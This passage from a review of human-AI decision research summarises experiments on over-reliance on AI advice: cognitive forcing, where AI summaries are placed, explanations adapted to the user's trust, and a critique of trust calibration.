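Other measures try to make people think harder about the information they already have. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos studied *cognitive forcing functions*, which are features that stop people from accepting an answer too quickly. One of these makes people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. According to Ventura and colleagues' summary of the evidence, this reduces over-reliance, even when people also get explanations.

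Most experiments on reliance ask participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's, so participants may accept bad advice less often than people at work who see the AI's answer straight away.

A milder approach is to give people only part of an explanation. In the two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), 474 people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected errors in a text. An AI gave them suggestions with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The partial explanations reduced over-reliance. People who enjoy effortful thinking (a high *need for cognition*) benefited more from explanations and performed better. Measures that depend on extra thought may therefore be least effective for people who don't enjoy it.

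People also have good reasons not to check everything. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how likely it is to prevent a loss:

value of a check = chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × loss from the error

Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time, a check reveals four out of five errors, and each error costs $50. A check is then worth $4, so a person should skip it if the time it takes is worth more than that, even though some errors will get through. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, the check is worth 80 cents. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to AI explanations in 2023. This reasoning suggests that designers could reduce over-reliance by making checks quicker, without asking users to be more diligent.

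*Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports an unusually large benefit from explanations in work where people can check them against what they see. Workers from an electronics factory inspected products for defects, making 9,600 assessments in total. Those who saw an explanation with the AI's advice had a median error rate about one fifth as high as those who saw only the advice. Radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays also did better with explanations. Haag's review found a far smaller average gain, but it covered many tasks where explanations are harder to verify.

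Making errors easier to correct should also help, since participants in a study by Beck and colleagues accepted more wrong suggestions when corrections took more work. But people can also use a quick check in place of a better one. In a study by Warren and colleagues, explanations made participants less likely to open every source document.

### Raising the stakes

People should check advice more carefully when an error would do more harm. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) tested whether people do this and whether it helps. Participants examined computer-generated X-rays of creatures made of blocks and diagnosed an invented bone disease. They first judged 40 images alone, then judged them again in a different order with advice from an AI that was right on 28 of them.

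One group read that the disease was mild and that they would keep a £1.50 bonus if they got at least 75% right. The other group read that it was life-threatening and that they needed 90% to keep the full £4.50. Everyone received £4.50 in the end. The analysis covered 52 people.

The group with higher stakes took longer to decide with the AI but was no more accurate, and it accepted significantly more wrong advice. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, people in this group typically kept their answer in 33% of cases, compared with 42% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups reported about the same level of trust.

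Johnson's reported coefficients imply that, in the low-stakes group, the odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice roughly tripled with each standard deviation of extra decision time. In the high-stakes group, the odds hardly changed. This is a weaker result than Johnson's conclusion that, with higher stakes, people increasingly deferred to wrong advice the longer they deliberated.

The stakes also probably felt similar to both groups, since each gave the importance of the diagnosis a median rating of five out of five. But the high-stakes group had a much harder target, which may have made them doubt their own judgement and defer to the AI. The experiment gives reason to doubt that pressure alone improves reliance, but it is too small to show that pressure makes reliance worse.

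### Changing where the AI's summary appears

Shopping sites and search engines often put an AI summary above the material it summarizes. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested how much this placement matters. They showed 278 Americans four products from Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash, and asked how they felt about each one and how likely they were to buy it for a friend. Half saw an AI summary of customer reviews and then four of the reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. Participants rated the product again after each step. The summary and the reviews could each be positive or negative, so they sometimes conflicted.

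The summary moved people's feelings about a product by roughly 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came first, but by only 0.4 when it came second. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and people sided more with them when the two conflicted. Wang and colleagues attribute the effect of order to anchoring, in which the first piece of information sets a starting point for later judgements. Some of this effect may be sensible, because a summary adds little for someone who has just read several reviews.

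People underestimated the summary's influence. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews for 16% of the products they saw, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did for about 28%. Someone who says they already discount AI summaries may ignore a warning about them, but changing where the summary appears works whether or not they notice its influence.

Placing the summary below the reviews would suit people's stated preference for reviews, but it would remove much of the summary's convenience. It would also reduce the influence of both accurate and misleading summaries. Wang and colleagues made their positive and negative summaries by rewriting real ones, and the experiment had no correct rating for a dog leash, so it measured influence and can't show whether a different order would lead to better purchases.

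### Adapting to the user's trust

All these measures treat sceptical and credulous users the same way. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, suggest that an AI should instead respond to how much the user trusts it at that moment. They tested this with lay people who answered school science questions and with doctors who diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, made a final choice, learned the correct answer and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

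In the first part of the research, Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether that trust rating predicted what people did on the next problem. They looked only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, grouped these by the latest trust rating, and correlated the ratings with the average behaviour at each level. The ranges cover three settings: science questions with a well-calibrated AI, science questions with an overconfident AI, and diagnosis with a well-calibrated AI.

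| Behaviour on the next problem | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Switching to the AI's answer | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Switching when the AI was wrong | 0.50 to 0.78 |
| Keeping one's own answer when the AI was right | −0.90 to −0.74 |

Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

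These correlations are much higher than the 0.425 in Warren and colleagues' experiment, partly because they compare averages. A trust rating therefore predicts one doctor's next decision far less reliably than these correlations suggest. But the ratings were better timed than in most earlier research, because people gave each one just before the decision it was supposed to predict.

Srinivasan and Thomason describe very high or low trust as a bias that impairs people's judgement. But the same pattern would arise if trust changed only how readily people switch to the AI's answer, and not how well they tell right advice from wrong.

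In the second part, the AI added a few sentences supporting its answer when trust was rated 4 or lower. When trust was rated above 8, it added a reason why its answer might be wrong, which the researchers call a counter-explanation. GPT-4o had written both kinds of text in advance. Each condition had 30 lay people or 20 doctors. The table shows how disagreements changed at the relevant level of trust, compared with people who got no explanations.

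| Outcome | Supporting explanation at low trust | Counter-explanation at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted error | Under-reliance down 13–31% | Over-reliance down 10–23% |
| Both kinds of error combined | Down 9–38% | Down 19–36% |
| Final accuracy | Up 10–19% | Up 8–20% |

The combined error rate fell in both cases, so the explanations didn't just replace one kind of error with the other. The gains were smaller when measured across all disagreements, because the AI behaved as usual when trust was moderate. Using both kinds of explanation in the same session worked better than using either alone.

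The same explanations were less useful when people saw them every time. Always showing supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy, and always showing counter-explanations made lay people with the overconfident AI do worse when their trust was high. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who see many misleading explanations stop believing them.

Some of the benefit may have come from waiting, because people who got a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before they could give a final answer. In a separate test on science questions, a 10-second pause after the advice reduced errors when trust was high, even without an explanation. When trust was low, a 10-second message before the advice saying the AI was "thinking" didn't help.

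The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, in a test with 60 people.

| Outcome | Ordinary advice | Advice adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final accuracy at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The researchers randomly assigned people to conditions, but the explanations could change people's later trust and therefore which decisions counted as high-trust or low-trust. So these comparisons may partly reflect different people or different problems.

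A bigger obstacle is that users' trust is hard to measure in real products. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the course of the interaction, but the estimates correlated with people's own ratings at only 0.25 to 0.51. None could reliably detect moments of very high or low trust. A product could prompt users to rate their trust after every decision, but many would find that tiresome. The experiments also gave people the correct answer each time, which few real users get.

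The right threshold depends on how accurate the AI is. The simulated AI was right 64% or 71% of the time, about as often as the participants, so very high trust in it was a mistake. If an AI is right 95% of the time, the user is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the AI is right in 89% of their disagreements. Counter-explanations would then mostly be arguments against correct answers. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem with a much better AI. They also warn that a company could use a model of its users' trust to manipulate them, and recommend telling users that the system is tracking their trust.

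Harvard's engineering school describes a system that adapts to the user's skill, the user's need for cognition (how much they enjoy effortful thinking) and the AI's confidence. It can show a full recommendation, give a partial explanation or withhold the answer. Designers can train it to maximize either immediate accuracy or long-term learning. These goals may conflict because giving people the answer may be the quickest way to get it right, but they may learn more by working it out themselves.

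### Whether trust is the right target

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers apply trust calibration to many decisions it doesn't fit. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter. The AI is right about the distance, but the path has no shelter, and the hiker follows the advice, slips in the rain and injures their head. Knowing that the hiker trusted a correct recommendation helps us very little in judging whether the decision was good.

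Their argument depends on a distinction from decision theory. In a *small-world* problem, the options, possible outcomes and goals are all known, even if some probabilities are not. In a *large-world* problem, some of the options, outcomes or goals are unknown or can't be known. Trust calibration requires a definite standard of correctness that stays the same, yet talking to an AI may change what a person wants. It also takes the question as given, although working out what to ask may be the hardest part of the decision.

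Benk and Sokol also point out that following advice is only one way to handle uncertainty. The hiker could wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask someone more experienced. They propose that AI systems should help people choose between such strategies and work out their goals, as well as recommend an option. They think researchers should then judge the process by whether it represented the person's goals well and used a suitable strategy.

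They accept that trust calibration is useful for well-defined problems, the kind used in most experiments on reliance. A defender can add that larger problems often contain well-defined ones. For example, a patient's values affect whether to have an operation but usually don't affect whether a scan shows a tumour, so the patient still needs to know how far to rely on the AI's reading of the scan.

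A defender could also call the hiker's mistake poor calibration, since the tool was reliable about distance and the hiker treated it as reliable about which path to take. The remedy would then be to make clear what the tool's accuracy covers. This would help the hiker, but it doesn't help when nobody can say what would count as a correct recommendation, as with advice on whether to leave a job.

Helping people with their goals and strategies doesn't remove the need for trust either. An AI that helps someone list their options may leave out an important one, as GPT-4's edited advice did in Colombatto and colleagues' planning experiment. So the person still has to decide how much to rely on the list.

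Benk and Sokol discuss the objection that trust calibration only needs a better formal basis, such as Guo and colleagues' framework. They reply that the framework works only after someone has defined the decision and settled how to value its outcomes. They admit that their own alternative is hard to apply, because most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success after a head injury, however sound the reasoning. A defender of trust calibration can add that final answers are much easier to compare across experiments than the quality of people's reasoning.

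Even in small-world problems, people can have well-calibrated trust in an AI without knowing which advice to reject. The experiments in *Adjust for Trust* partly avoid this problem by using trust as a sign that people may need help and judging the results by their decisions.
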